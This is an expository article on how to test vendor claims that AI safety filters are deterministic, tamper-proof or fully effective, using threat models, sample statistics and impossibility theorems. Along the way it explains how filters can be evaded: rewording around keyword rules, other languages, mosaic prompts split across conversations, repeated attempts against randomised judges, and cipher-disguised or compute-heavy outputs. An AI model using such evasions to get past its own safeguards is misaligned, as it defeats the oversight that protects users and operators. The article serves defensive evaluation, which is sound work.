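# Testing claims that AI safety filters are deterministic, tamper-resistant and hard to evade

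## What the claims say and how a threat model makes them testable

An AI safety filter is software that inspects the input or output of an AI model and passes or blocks it according to a policy. Most such filters guard large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A bank, for example, wants to keep its website chatbot from giving one customer's balance to another. Neither the model's training nor written instructions reliably prevent that, so the bank adds a second program to check what goes into or comes out of the model. Vendors sell these programs as guardrails, AI firewalls or policy engines.

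Vendors also make assurance claims for safety filters. An assurance claim is a statement that a system has a particular property under stated conditions, offered as a reason to rely on the system. Vendors often describe a filter as "deterministic", "tamper-proof" or "100% effective". These terms name separate properties, though a buyer could easily take them as different ways of praising the same engineering. Evidence for one is almost no evidence for another. It is also hard to say what test result would disprove these claims as vendors usually word them.

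### Where a filter sits and how it decides

The filter usually sits between the users and the model. In *Why an AI Firewall Has to Be Deterministic, Not Another Model*, Sphere Partners puts the product it sells to regulated businesses there. The filter checks every prompt (the text that a person or program sends to the model) for data that should not leave the firm, such as national ID numbers and health identifiers, and every completion (the model's answer) for content that should not reach a user. It also checks for attacks, including prompt injection (instructions that somebody has hidden in text the model will process) and jailbreaks (attempts to get the model to drop its restrictions).

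Some products act at a later stage, when an AI agent tries to use a tool. An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, for instance to query a database or send an email. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes the Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source layer that checks each tool call against a policy before the tool runs. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard by which agents find and use tools.) A tool call is part of the model's output, and the toolkit passes or blocks it. Claims about the toolkit therefore raise the same questions as claims about filters, even though Microsoft says that it governs what an agent does and does not filter what the model says.

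A filter can decide what to block in three main ways, wherever it sits. The oldest is a set of fixed rules. A rule may be a list of forbidden words, a pattern for strings of characters (sixteen digits in a row look like a card number) or a numerical limit. PolicyLayer, which sells such rules for agents, gives the example of a policy that refuses any single charge above $500 and stops further charges once the day's total reaches $10,000. An allowlist is the strict version, in which the filter blocks everything that isn't on the list.

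A trained classifier relies on labeled examples instead of written rules. Its makers collect texts, label each one as harmful or harmless, and adjust the numerical weights of a statistical model until its scores separate the two groups. The classifier then scores each new text, and the filter blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Nobody can point to a specific rule that a blocked text broke, because the score depends on many weights together.

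The remaining option is a language model as judge, which receives the text with written instructions and returns a verdict. Rapidflare's *How We Built a 100% Effective Multi-Layer Safety Filter* gives a detailed example. Rapidflare builds question-answering agents for the electronics industry, some of which run on public chat servers. Its filter gives a model the conversation so far, the customer's name, a description of the agent and the customer's rules for what counts as on-topic. The model then sorts the query into one of five classes: safe, jailbreak, off-topic, injection or harmful intent. Rapidflare calls this component a classifier, so a vendor's name for a component is a poor guide to how it works.

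Builders often combine these kinds of filter. In the pipeline of indepth.dev's *Building Model Armor*, rules and a classifier check every prompt, and a language-model judge checks it only when the classifier returns "uncertain". Another step removes injected instructions from the prompt. The model's answer then goes through rules again, a stricter classifier and a final set of patterns. Such a pipeline can be perfectly repeatable for a prompt that the first rule blocks but much less repeatable for one that reaches the judge.

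AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, sells a check that doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a language model first translates an answer into statements of formal logic. The system then proves or disproves those statements against rules the customer has taken from its own documents, such as an HR handbook. The check returns findings but doesn't block anything by itself, so it works as a filter only if the customer's application acts on those findings.

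### The case for deterministic filters, and what their makers claim

A deterministic filter gives the same verdict every time for the same input, rules, version and state. Sphere Partners makes the fullest case for this property, and much of it is right. The case starts with an auditor or regulator asking a firm to show that a control works. With fixed rules, the firm can list everything the filter catches, write a test case for each item and rerun all the tests after every change. It can also name the exact rule that removed a customer's ID number from a prompt, or rerun a decision from six months ago and get the same result.

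In Sphere's view, a language model as judge allows none of this. Its answers may shift with temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is), with the model's version and with the phrasing of the input, and afterwards the firm has no record of why the judge let something through. The judge also delays every message by adding a second model call. Sphere's strongest argument is that attackers get past the first model with words, and the judge also reads words, so the same techniques may work on it, whereas a fixed rule contains no model to persuade.

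Sphere Partners also responds to the worry that rules are brittle. Its staff add patterns for new techniques to the library, as other security firms do with their signature sets. A classifier may still flag suspicious traffic for human review, but the decision to block must come from a rule.

Parts of this argument are weaker than they seem. An update to the pattern library is also a version change, and it can alter a verdict just as a model update can. Rewording an input can change a keyword rule's verdict at least as easily as a model's. The test cases are useful, but they cover only what the author of the rules had in mind. Other sellers of fixed rules admit such limits. PolicyLayer concedes that its rules cannot catch new attacks that nobody has written a rule for. Data443, which sells run-time controls for AI agents, writes that deterministic rules do not handle natural-language intent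 "in any deep sense" and recommends them for structured decisions such as payments and file operations.

The headline claims are bolder. Rapidflare puts "100% Effective" in its title. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) describes the toolkit as the first to address all ten agent risks on a list by OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software security risks, and says it does so with "deterministic, sub-millisecond policy enforcement". AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) offers "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs" and "provable assurance". AWS repeated the 99% figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). Academic work makes similar claims. *GaleStorm™*, by Young, Teske and Thornton, proposes a system for auditing medical bills and digital-asset transactions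 in which "identical inputs yield identical outputs" and every verdict leaves a tamper-evident receipt.

Any evidence offered for these claims comes from the makers themselves. Sphere Partners cites no test of its product. Young and colleagues report how long it took to verify a receipt, but they describe the tests of determinism and the red-teaming (testing a system by having people or programs try to make it fail) as future work. AWS published the 99% figure for its own product, and the words "up to" make it very hard to refute, since a result of 80% on one customer's documents would not contradict it.

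Rapidflare tested its filter in-house with 940 queries from ToxiGen, an academic collection of statements about demographic groups. The input filter blocked 926 of them and let 14 through. Rapidflare arrives at 100% because the chatbot behind the filter found nothing about those 14 in its product documents and declined to engage, so the figure describes the filter and the chatbot together. One of the 14, "Most Muslims are actually very peaceful people", does not appear harmful. Everything in ToxiGen is also off-topic for a chatbot that answers questions about electronics, so a filter that blocked every message that didn't mention electronics would do very well on this test without recognising any hate speech. Rapidflare gives the false positive rate (the share of harmless inputs that the filter wrongly blocks) as "zero" in one place and "near-zero" in another.

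Microsoft's smaller test used 60 prompts, of which 45 were adversarial inputs (inputs made on purpose to get a wrong verdict) and 15 were valid requests. When only written instructions restrained the agent, it violated the policy in 26.67% of cases. Microsoft describes this as more than one in four adversarial scenarios, which would be 12 of the 45, but the percentage also fits 16 of all 60 prompts. The only figure for the toolkit itself is second-hand. *Agent Governance Toolkit treats AI agent safety like infrastructure*, on maxrave.dev, cites the project's README file for a violation rate of 0.00%.

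AWS and Microsoft are both far more careful outside their headline claims. AWS warns in its documentation that the reasoning checks don't protect against prompt injection, and that a "valid" result covers only the parts of a text that the policy's variables capture. Its example is a student who says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine, the check may find the statement valid. AWS adds that accuracy depends on how well the language model translates ordinary sentences into logic. The proof begins only after this translation, so if the translation is wrong, the proof doesn't establish that the original sentence is valid.

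Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* also openly states that the toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts the agent's reasoning. The launch post had presented a "semantic intent classifier" as a defense against an attacker hijacking an agent's goal. Both statements may be true, if the classifier catches the hijacked action and misses the corruption that led to it. But a buyer who had read only the launch post would expect more protection than the toolkit provides.

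### One keyword and three properties

Leena AI's *What are Deterministic Guardrails?* describes a harmless rule that helps distinguish the properties. A user asks a workplace assistant for the chief executive's salary. The word "salary" is on a list of sensitive topics, so the filter stops the message before it reaches the model and replies that it cannot discuss salaries. Leena AI adds that this "ensures safety".

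Suppose a firm keeps this rule in a read-only file, has the server check the file's cryptographic signature before loading it, and lets only the head of security sign a new version. The rule is now about as hard to alter as software can be. It is also deterministic, because the filter always refuses a message containing "salary". But if an employee asks what the chief executive earns, the filter will pass the message every time, because it doesn't contain that word.

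This is evasion, which means getting forbidden content past an intact, correctly running filter. Nobody tampered with the filter, and its verdicts stayed consistent. The filter also refuses a colleague who asks which day the firm pays salaries, a false positive that is just as reproducible.

Other combinations are also possible. A language model judge whose answers are partly random might catch the question about earnings nearly every time, which would make it fairly hard to evade but not deterministic. A well-made rule set in a file that every employee can edit is deterministic but not tamper-resistant, and it stays deterministic even after someone weakens the rules.

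The definition of determinism includes the filter's state because the same request can get different results as that state changes. PolicyLayer says its spending policy gives the same result for the same input every time. But a $400 charge that passes in the morning will fail in the evening if other charges have used up the day's $10,000 limit. The company's claim is true only if "input" includes the running total, and a tester who did not know that would wrongly report that the policy is not deterministic.

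"Tamper-proof" also needs to be separated into two properties. A filter is tamper-resistant if an attacker with stated access and resources would find it hard to alter, disable or bypass. It is tamper-evident if somebody can detect an alteration afterwards, even if nothing prevented it. Much of the tamper protection that vendors offer is of the second kind, and it often covers the log more than the filter. Sphere's product writes its decisions to a tamper-evident ledger. Microsoft's toolkit keeps logs whose entries are chained together by hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the content. Young and colleagues bind each verdict to a hash of the policy that produced it. An auditor can use such records to establish what a filter decided and under which policy, but not whether the decision was right. A faultless record of the question about earnings would show that the filter let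 it through, but not whether it should have.

### Building the threat model

How hard a filter is to alter or evade depends on the attacker. A threat model is a statement of what the defender wants to protect, from whom, and what knowledge, access and budget the attacker has. Without one, readers can interpret "secure" however they like.

An invented filter that screens requests to a bank's chatbot illustrates the steps. It runs on the bank's server, between the chat window and the language model, and compares each customer's message with a file of keyword and pattern rules. It either forwards the message to the model or returns a standard refusal. The bank's policy forbids requests for another person's account details or for help deceiving the bank. The maker advertises the filter as "tamper-proof, fully deterministic, blocks all harmful requests".

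The bank begins by listing what it wants to protect, with customers' account data first. The list also includes the rule file and the log, because protecting the data depends on them. It includes service to honest customers as well, because a filter that refused everybody would keep the data safe but make the chatbot useless.

The threat model then states the attacker's goals precisely enough to test. A tester can clearly succeed or fail at "obtaining a reply that contains the balance of an account the attacker does not hold", whereas "misusing the chatbot" is too vague. Switching off a rule is a different goal that needs a different test and probably a different kind of attacker.

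The attacker's knowledge can range from nothing to a full copy of the rules, and makers have some influence over it. Rapidflare words its refusals so that they do not reveal which check stopped a message, because detailed feedback would help an attacker refine the next attempt. Microsoft publishes the toolkit's source code, so anyone who attacks it can study the mechanism, though not the private policies that a firm has loaded. A test that assumes an ignorant attacker will make the filter look stronger than it is, and the result will no longer apply once the rules leak. It therefore seems wiser to give the simulated attacker more knowledge than the bank expects a real one to have.

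Access is separate from knowledge. A member of the public can type into the chat window, a customer can do so from inside an account, a support employee may be able to read files on the server, and an administrator can change them. A claim about tampering is almost meaningless unless it specifies which of these people it covers, because the administrator's job includes altering the filter.

The threat model also specifies the attacker's budget of messages, days, and money or computing power. A filter that blocks ten attempts may fail on the five-hundredth. If the bank locks an account after twenty refusals, an attacker gets twenty refused attempts per account, and the total depends on how many accounts the attacker can open.

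The last step is to find the points of attack, using established routines. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, a guide for systems with AI agents, has the analyst list all components (models, data stores, tools, user interfaces), mark the trust boundaries between them and trace every data flow. A trust boundary is a place where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* applies STRIDE to the toolkit's main trust boundaries. STRIDE is an old software security checklist whose letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

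The inventory for the example filter includes several things that the advertisement leaves out. The first is any path to the model that bypasses the filter, such as a mobile app added later. The second is the update process, since anyone who can push a new rule file controls the verdicts. The third is what the filter does when something breaks. Rapidflare's filter fails open, meaning that a query goes through if the safety check hits an error or times out. The company says it chose this deliberately to favour legitimate users, with later stages as a fallback. Microsoft's toolkit denies access when an error occurs during evaluation. But if a developer forgets to load any policy files, it allows everything by default, and the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed". Microsoft credits an outside red-team analysis by a firm named Periculo with discovering that risk.

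A series of actions can cause harm even when each one is allowed. In Microsoft's example, an agent's policy lets it read a database and post messages to a chat service. The agent could read the customer list and then post it in a public channel, and the toolkit would correctly approve both actions because the policy allows each one. The example filter also examines each message on its own, so the bank should test whole conversations as well.

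### From advertisement to testable statement

Once the bank has written down its threat model, it can turn the maker's claims into statements that a test could refute. Each statement must specify the property, the exact version, the conditions, the attacker, the evidence and an expiry date. The version matters because a test of last month's rule file doesn't show how this month's performs. The expiry date matters because attackers learn and customers change how they write, so results can become outdated even if the filter stays the same.

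| Entry | "Fully deterministic" | "Tamper-proof" | "Blocks all harmful requests" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | The same message always gets the same verdict | Nobody in the stated group can alter, disable or route around the filter | The filter passes fewer than 1% of forbidden requests and blocks fewer than 1% of harmless ones |
| Version | Filter 2.3, rule file 41 | Filter 2.3, rule file 41, server configuration 12 | Filter 2.3, rule file 41, bank policy 5 |
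| Conditions | The bank's live servers, at normal and peak load, with the same stored state before each run | The live configuration, with every chat channel included | Random draws from three months of real messages, which two reviewers have labelled under the policy |
| Attacker | None | A customer with one account; an employee with read-only access to the server; five working days each | None: ordinary customers |
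| Evidence | 1,000 different messages, 100 runs each, with a complete log | A report by testers from outside the maker's firm | 300 forbidden and 300 harmless messages, with no error in either group |
| Expiry | Any change of filter, rules or servers; six months at the latest | Any change of version or of access rights; six months at the latest | Any change of filter, rules or policy; three months at the latest |

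The statement about determinism is false if even one message gets two different verdicts. The statement now lists the conditions under which it applies instead of using the word "fully". If the maker objects that verdicts may differ at peak load, that is useful to know, and the maker can narrow the claim.

A single successful unauthorised change refutes the "tamper-proof" statement. The statement excludes administrators because nobody could honestly claim that they are unable to change the rules. The bank can cover them with a separate, tamper-evident statement: if an administrator changes a rule, an entry appears within one minute in a log that the same administrator cannot edit. A tester can try to refute this by having an administrator change a rule and timing the log entry.

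The third phrase is the hardest to make testable. No number of successes can prove "all", and one failure disproves it, so a rate must replace it. "Harmful" needs a written policy and reviewers who label the messages without knowing the filter's verdicts. Otherwise, the maker can always answer that a message that got through was not harmful. The test must report the block rate for harmless messages alongside the rate for forbidden ones, because a filter can block all harmful requests by blocking everything.

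Even then, the last column covers only ordinary customers, while the advertisement leads readers to think of attackers. A fourth statement is therefore needed for a tester who has one customer account and knows that the filter uses keyword rules but has not seen the file. The claim is that this tester, sending up to 500 messages for each goal, reaches none of 20 goals that the bank has listed beforehand. Reaching one goal refutes it. The attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed, may count goals or single attempts. If the tester reaches one goal out of 20, the rate is 5% by goals but about one in 10,000, or 0.01%, by messages. Both figures are correct, but a vendor would probably advertise the lower one.

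### What a clean run of tests can establish

In the table's test, a filter must handle 300 forbidden messages without an error. A short calculation from that result puts its failure rate below 1%.

Let p be the true failure rate, the probability that the filter passes a forbidden message which the testers have drawn at random. The probability that it blocks one such message is 1 − p. If the draws are independent of one another, the probability that it blocks n messages in a row is (1 − p)^n. A filter with a high failure rate would be unlikely to manage a long clean run. The conventional cut-off for "unlikely" is 5%, so the testers look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have a probability of exactly 0.05:

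(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

With n = 300, the bound is 1%. Ninety-five per cent confidence means that if the true failure rate were 1% or more, a clean run of 300 would occur at most about one time in twenty. The bound is the highest rate that the test leaves reasonably open, not an estimate of the true rate. Even a 1% failure rate may be too high. If the bank's chatbot received 10,000 forbidden requests a year, a filter with that rate would let about 100 through. Testers need 3,000 clean trials to lower the bound to 0.1%, and three million to lower it to one in a million.

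Under this formula, the makers' own figures are compatible with failure rates above zero. If the 0.00% for Microsoft's toolkit comes from zero violations in 45 adversarial prompts, the true rate could be as high as about 6%, or roughly one in sixteen. Rapidflare's 940 queries without an end-to-end failure give an upper bound of about 0.3% for the filter and the chatbot together. The formula does not apply to the input filter alone, because 14 queries got through it. The filter's observed failure rate is 1.5%, and the corresponding upper bound is about 2.3%.

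Trials can easily fail to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one question are much closer to one trial than to 300. Sending a deterministic filter the same message 300 times gives the same verdict each time, which is good evidence of determinism but counts as only one trial for estimating the failure rate. Because repeating a message adds no randomness, the randomness has to come from the choice of messages.

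The bound also holds only for inputs drawn in the same way, and from the same population, as those in the test. A test on 300 random messages from the bank's customers supports a statement about those customers' messages next month, as long as their habits do not change much, while a test on ToxiGen statements supports a statement only about more ToxiGen statements. An attacker searches for messages the filter lets through, however rare they are, and needs to find only one. If the filter is deterministic, that message will keep working until somebody changes the rules. The 300 clean trials in the table are therefore not evidence for or against the fourth statement, about the tester with 20 goals and 500 messages for each. The bank can test that statement only by letting somebody attack the filter.

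## Why a deterministic filter can be evaded, and what proofs add

An attacker can evade a filter even if it always gives the same verdict on the same message. A filter is a function f that assigns "pass" or "block" to every possible input, and determinism means only that f is fixed. The policy separately classifies each input as having forbidden content or not. To evade the filter, the attacker needs one message x with forbidden content for which f(x) is "pass". Determinism doesn't rule out such messages, and it ensures that any message that passes once will pass every time.

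### How forbidden content gets through

A rule checks the characters in a message, but a policy nearly always forbids a meaning. The rule against the word "salary" missed a question about what the chief executive earns. The firm can add "earns" to the list, but there are far too many possible variations to list them all. If each word in a ten-word question has three usable substitutes, the question can be written in 4^10 ways (over a million), even without changing the word order, misspelling anything or switching to another language. A trained classifier covers many of these variations without a list because it generalises from examples. But it also computes its score from the characters in the text, and it can go wrong on text unlike its training data.

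The filter may also miss input that the model behind it can process. The example bank's keyword rules are in English, but its language model probably handles Polish and Welsh quite well. A filter may check only the latest message while the model receives the whole conversation, or it may stop reading a long document before the model does. This gap tends to grow when the bank upgrades to a more capable model, which can interpret more unusual inputs while the rules stay the same. The bank could translate every message into English before checking it, but the verdict would then depend on the translation as well as the rules.

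Even a filter that judged the meaning of every message perfectly could miss harm that an attacker spreads over several requests. Suppose a workplace assistant may answer questions about average pay but not about anybody's individual pay. An employee asks for the average pay of the five directors and gets £300,000. In another conversation, the same employee asks for the average pay of the four directors other than the chief executive and gets £250,000. Both questions comply with the policy, but together the answers reveal the chief executive's pay. The five directors earn £1.5 million in total and the four earn £1 million, so the chief executive earns £500,000.

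Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call this kind of attack a mosaic prompt. They point out that a filter cannot detect how the pieces fit together if the user asks for each in a separate conversation. A filter that stored each employee's questions might detect the connection, but not if a colleague asked the second question. Glukhov and colleagues also concede that the attacker has to know which pieces to ask for and how to combine them, and someone who knows that much may not need the model.

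### Fixed and randomised filters

A language model judge whose answers are partly random fails in a different way. Suppose it passes one particular forbidden message with probability q each time, independently of earlier attempts. The probability that it blocks n attempts in a row is (1 − q)^n, so the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 1% and n = 300, the attacker's chance of success is about 95%. It reaches 50% after 69 attempts. A filter that blocks a message 99 times out of 100 therefore offers little protection against someone who can keep resending it.

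For a deterministic filter, q is either 0 or 1 for each message, so 300 copies of a blocked message produce 300 refusals. This is an advantage, but the attacker can change the wording. If one in a hundred of the attacker's wordings passes, each independently of the others, trying 300 different wordings also gives a 95% chance that at least one passes. In practice, similar wordings tend to fail together, so the search may well take longer, and it takes more work than resending the same text.

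The bigger difference comes after the first success. A message that gets past the fixed filter once will get past it every time, for everybody. If the attacker posts it online and 1,000 people send it once each, all 1,000 get through. With the randomised filter and q = 1%, about ten would get through and the other 990 would leave refusals in the log. The bank can act on those refusals. If it locks an account after twenty of them, the attacker has only an 18% chance of success per account and needs about fifteen accounts for a 95% chance.

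Repeatability also helps the defender. Once the bank learns of a bypass, its staff can replay the message from the log, confirm that it passes, change the rules and check that the new version blocks it. They can then keep the message as a regression test, rerunning it after every later change to check that it is still blocked. With the randomised filter, one blocked rerun after a repair is almost no evidence that the repair worked, because the filter would have blocked 99 out of 100 reruns before it. By the 3/n rule, the staff would need about 300 reruns, all blocked, to conclude that q had fallen below 1%.

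A fixed filter is therefore a good choice for a defender who finds out about bypasses and repairs them quickly. If a bypass goes unnoticed for months, the attacker can keep using it because it works every time. The regression test also covers only the message that got through, so a reworded version may still get past the filter.

One possible compromise is to choose a secret setting at random once for each customer and then keep it fixed. Each bank's filter would still give repeatable verdicts, but a message that passed one bank's filter might fail another's. All of this assumes that a filter sold as deterministic really is deterministic, which repetition tests can check.

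### What exact rules do well, and what they cost

Fixed rules work very well when their author can write down the forbidden property exactly, and permissions are the best example. The bank mainly worries that a reply might contain the balance of an account the customer doesn't hold. A filter that checks the wording of requests will miss some attempts, but a rule at the database can instead compare the account number in each query with the logged-in customer's accounts and block any query that doesn't match. As long as every query goes through this rule, the model never receives another customer's balance, so no phrasing can make the model reveal it.

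Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, generalise this idea. They distinguish a guard, which judges a model's output before it takes effect, from a monitor, which checks each action of a running program and can stop it. No guard can tell in advance, for every program, whether the program will ever delete a file, but a monitor only has to recognise the delete command when it arrives. They prove that a monitor can enforce a policy perfectly exactly when an algorithm can decide which sequences of actions the policy forbids. A policy that names the harmful actions meets this condition, which is a good argument for checking tool calls, as Microsoft's toolkit does.

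Format rules work well if whatever receives the text understands only the formats the rules check. A payment system that accepts amounts only in digits will reject an amount in words, so an attacker gains nothing by spelling it out. But a person reading a chatbot's reply understands "four thousand" as easily as "4,000", and a rule that checks for digits would miss the spelled-out amount.

Known secrets are also easy to match. There are about 7 × 10^35 possible passwords of twenty random letters and digits, so a filter that looks for a particular password will practically never block harmless text by coincidence. But the model might still output the password in an altered form, so it is safer not to give the model access to it.

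A small allowlist is the strictest option. Glukhov and colleagues propose limiting a model to approved templates. Their example is an email assistant with one template for scheduling a meeting with named people at a given time. Staff can examine every template before release, but the filter blocks many safe texts because nobody put them on the list. If the model's output is deterministic too, the provider could replace the model with a lookup table, which would be much less useful. Even then, the number of combinations grows quickly. With 20 permitted requests there are 3.2 million sequences of five, and somebody would have to check them to rule out a mosaic.

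Less drastic rules also block legitimate use. Suppose the bank's chatbot receives a million messages a year, of which 10,000 are forbidden. A filter that catches 99% of the forbidden messages and wrongly blocks 1% of the others will stop 9,900 of each, so half the messages it blocks are harmless. Broader rules usually make this worse. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) reports on a detector with a fixed list of English patterns that flagged 54.8% of a set of harmless structured texts and still missed attacks with non-English labels.

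A wrong refusal can also be a safety problem. Amer and colleagues warn that blocked content may include the information somebody needs to recognise a danger. For example, a customer of the bank might write that a stranger has phoned to ask for her password, and ask whether it is fraud. A rule that blocks messages containing "password" would block her message.

### Vassilev's theorem

In June 2026 NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts. The proof, by NIST senior scientist Apostol Vassilev, appears in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026). It extends the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that a system with a finite number of rules has limits on what it can prove. The trade press reported Vassilev's result without qualification, as the title of Help Net Security's *Every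 set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) suggests. If the theorem were true in that form, it would refute every claim to block all harmful requests without the need for a test.

The claim can't be true as stated, because a single rule that blocks every prompt is a finite set of guardrails that no prompt can get past. A correct theorem of this kind must assume that the system remains useful, and NIST mentions no such assumption in its announcement.

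The proof relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string of characters. A million repetitions of "ab" have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A string of a million random bits almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because no program much shorter than the string can output it. In 1974 Gregory Chaitin showed that any fixed proof system cannot prove that a particular string has a complexity above some limit, which depends on the system.

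Chaitin's argument is by contradiction. Suppose a proof system proves only true statements and can prove that a specific string has a complexity of more than one million bits. Someone could then write a program that goes through all possible proofs until it finds one of this kind, and then prints the string. The program contains the proof checker, a search loop and the number one million. If the checker and loop take up 50,000 bits and the number takes up 20, the program is 50,020 bits long. But it prints a string that, according to the proof, no program of a million bits or fewer can print. The system therefore cannot contain such a proof, although strings of that complexity exist.

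An earlier preprint, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), applies this argument to guardrails, with the policy's rules in place of the proof system and a prompt as x. The rules cannot prove that "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n". This statement is about how far the prompt can be compressed, and it has no bearing on whether the prompt is harmful or whether the filter passes it. A filter can block x without measuring its complexity, for instance by blocking all prompts of more than 1,000 characters. The preprint also takes x from a set that it defines as the prompts the policy blocks. So even if the rules cannot prove this statement about x, the argument needs a further step to show that x defeats the guardrails, and the proof does not appear to contain one.

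*Robust AI Security and Alignment* also has a version of the proof for a finite space of prompts, which is the realistic case because every model has a maximum input length. Here even the contradiction looks doubtful, because it arises only if n is larger than the length of the search program, which includes the checker. A neural-network checker with a billion 16-bit weights is 16 billion bits long. That is far longer than any prompt a chatbot is likely to accept, and a prompt's complexity can't be much greater than its length.

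The same gap is easier to see in Hasan (2026), *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, which Vassilev's work inspired. Hasan proves that for large enough n, no fixed verifier can prove the statement "x complies with the policy and the complexity of x exceeds n". This is correct, but only because the second half of the statement is unprovable by itself. Hasan then concludes that no verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity, which doesn't follow. For example, a policy might require a string of bits to begin with a 1. Half of all strings of any length comply, which meets the theorem's assumption that there are plenty of compliant cases. Some of these strings are extremely complex, but a verifier can certify every one of them by reading the first bit.

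Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. He recommends a constant search for new adversarial prompts, continuous updates, and plans to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. In NIST's announcement, he says the aim is that "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

A proof only that a bypass exists would not help estimate how hard the bypass is to find, and the announcement acknowledges that Vassilev's proof gives attackers no recipe. If one forbidden message in 10^30 got past a filter, an attacker who tried a million random ones per second would need about 3 × 10^16 years to find it. A bank could accept that filter but not one that an attacker could bypass on the third attempt, and a theorem proving only that a bypass exists would apply equally to both.

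### Rice's theorem and perfect filters

Rice's theorem, from 1953, matters for filters because language models read and write code. According to the theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. The theorem concerns what a program computes, so it doesn't apply to properties of the program's text, such as its length.

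The reasoning comes from the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a filter could always tell whether a program will ever delete customer records. Take any program Q, and write a new program that runs Q in isolation, where it can't touch the records, and deletes the records if Q stops. The filter would have to block the new program if Q stops and pass it if Q runs forever. That would solve the halting problem, so no such filter can exist. Glukhov and colleagues conclude from Rice's theorem that no filter can reliably detect whether the programs in a model's input or output are permissible.

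Amer and colleagues turn these classical results into an exact statement about filters. They call a guard sound if it blocks every forbidden output and permissive if it passes every permitted one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, by blocking everything or by passing everything. For a model that can produce any finite string, they prove that a guard can have both properties if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine for every output whether the policy forbids it. If such an algorithm exists, the guard can run it. Conversely, a guard that is both sound and permissive would itself provide such an algorithm.

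If the policy is undecidable, a sound guard, which blocks every forbidden output, must also block infinitely many permitted ones. A permissive guard, which passes every permitted output, must also let infinitely many forbidden ones through. A guard can still be useful, because the theorem only rules out doing both perfectly. Randomness doesn't remove this limit, since any randomised guard for an undecidable policy gives the wrong verdict on some output with a probability of at least one half.

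Amer and colleagues stress that the result sets no minimum for the average error rate. A guard could be wrong about infinitely many strings that no model will ever produce and still be right about nearly everything its users see. They also point out that some policies are decidable. For example, a filter can perfectly enforce a list of banned phrases, though the list may not be a good policy.

Limiting the length of inputs changes what Rice's theorem implies for filters even more. If a chatbot accepts at most 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 100, there are about 10^2000 possible messages. Because this number is finite, a table of the correct verdict for every message exists mathematically, and looking up a message in it is an algorithm. For this reason, Glukhov and colleagues accept that Rice's theorem does not technically apply to real computers. But nobody could write out or store such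 a table, and knowing that it exists doesn't tell us what its entries are.

The bank cannot always find out whether a program will ever delete records, but it can find out whether the program does so within one minute on a given input, by running it for one minute on an isolated copy of the system. A filter may also block every program it fails to analyse, though this blocks some honest but complicated programs. The theorem therefore does not settle how good a real filter can be for a given running time and a given number of honest programs blocked. Glukhov and colleagues note that malware detection suggests the practical problem is still hard.

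### Disguised outputs

Glukhov and colleagues' second theorem does hold for outputs of limited length. They assume that the model can apply any reversible transformation, such as a cipher, to its answer when a user asks. They also assume that the user may know how to reverse the transformation, while the filter sees only the result and cannot tell which transformation the model used. Finally, they require that any disguised version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the recipient can decode it.

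To prove this, suppose the policy permits text *a* and forbids text *b*. Some reversible transformation turns *b* into *a*, so *a* may be a disguised version of *b* that the user asked for. The requirement about disguised versions then forbids *a*, which contradicts the assumption that *a* is permitted. A consistent policy must therefore permit everything or nothing.

The logic holds, but the conclusion depends heavily on that last requirement. It would forbid even "See you at three", because two people could have agreed to use it as a code for something terrible. Few policies are meant that way. Amer and colleagues treat a policy as a fixed set of strings, regardless of what a recipient could decode from them, which removes this particular contradiction. The theorem does establish the narrower result that nobody can tell from an output alone what it means to a recipient with a private key.

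A filter that also sees the prompt might catch the request for a disguise, and Glukhov and colleagues say their theorem doesn't cover such filters. They also note that attackers usually don't know the forbidden answer in advance, so they can't choose a transformation that turns it into a specific innocent sentence. An attacker could use encryption instead, but the encrypted text would almost certainly not match any template on a small allowlist. The assumption about the model's abilities has probably become more realistic since 2023, when Glukhov and colleagues expected GPT-4 to struggle with such instructions.

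### Filters that are faster than the model

Unlike these theorems, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) addresses how much compute filtering takes. A filter normally has to use much less compute than the model it protects, and the paper proves that some models can exploit this difference.

Their main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but take a chosen amount of time to solve, however many computers the solver has. In the classic version, the solver takes a number and squares it t times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by another number, n. The setter makes n by multiplying two secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes can use a shortcut, but as far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another. If t is a billion, a model with time for a billion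 squarings can solve the puzzle, but a filter with time for only a million cannot.

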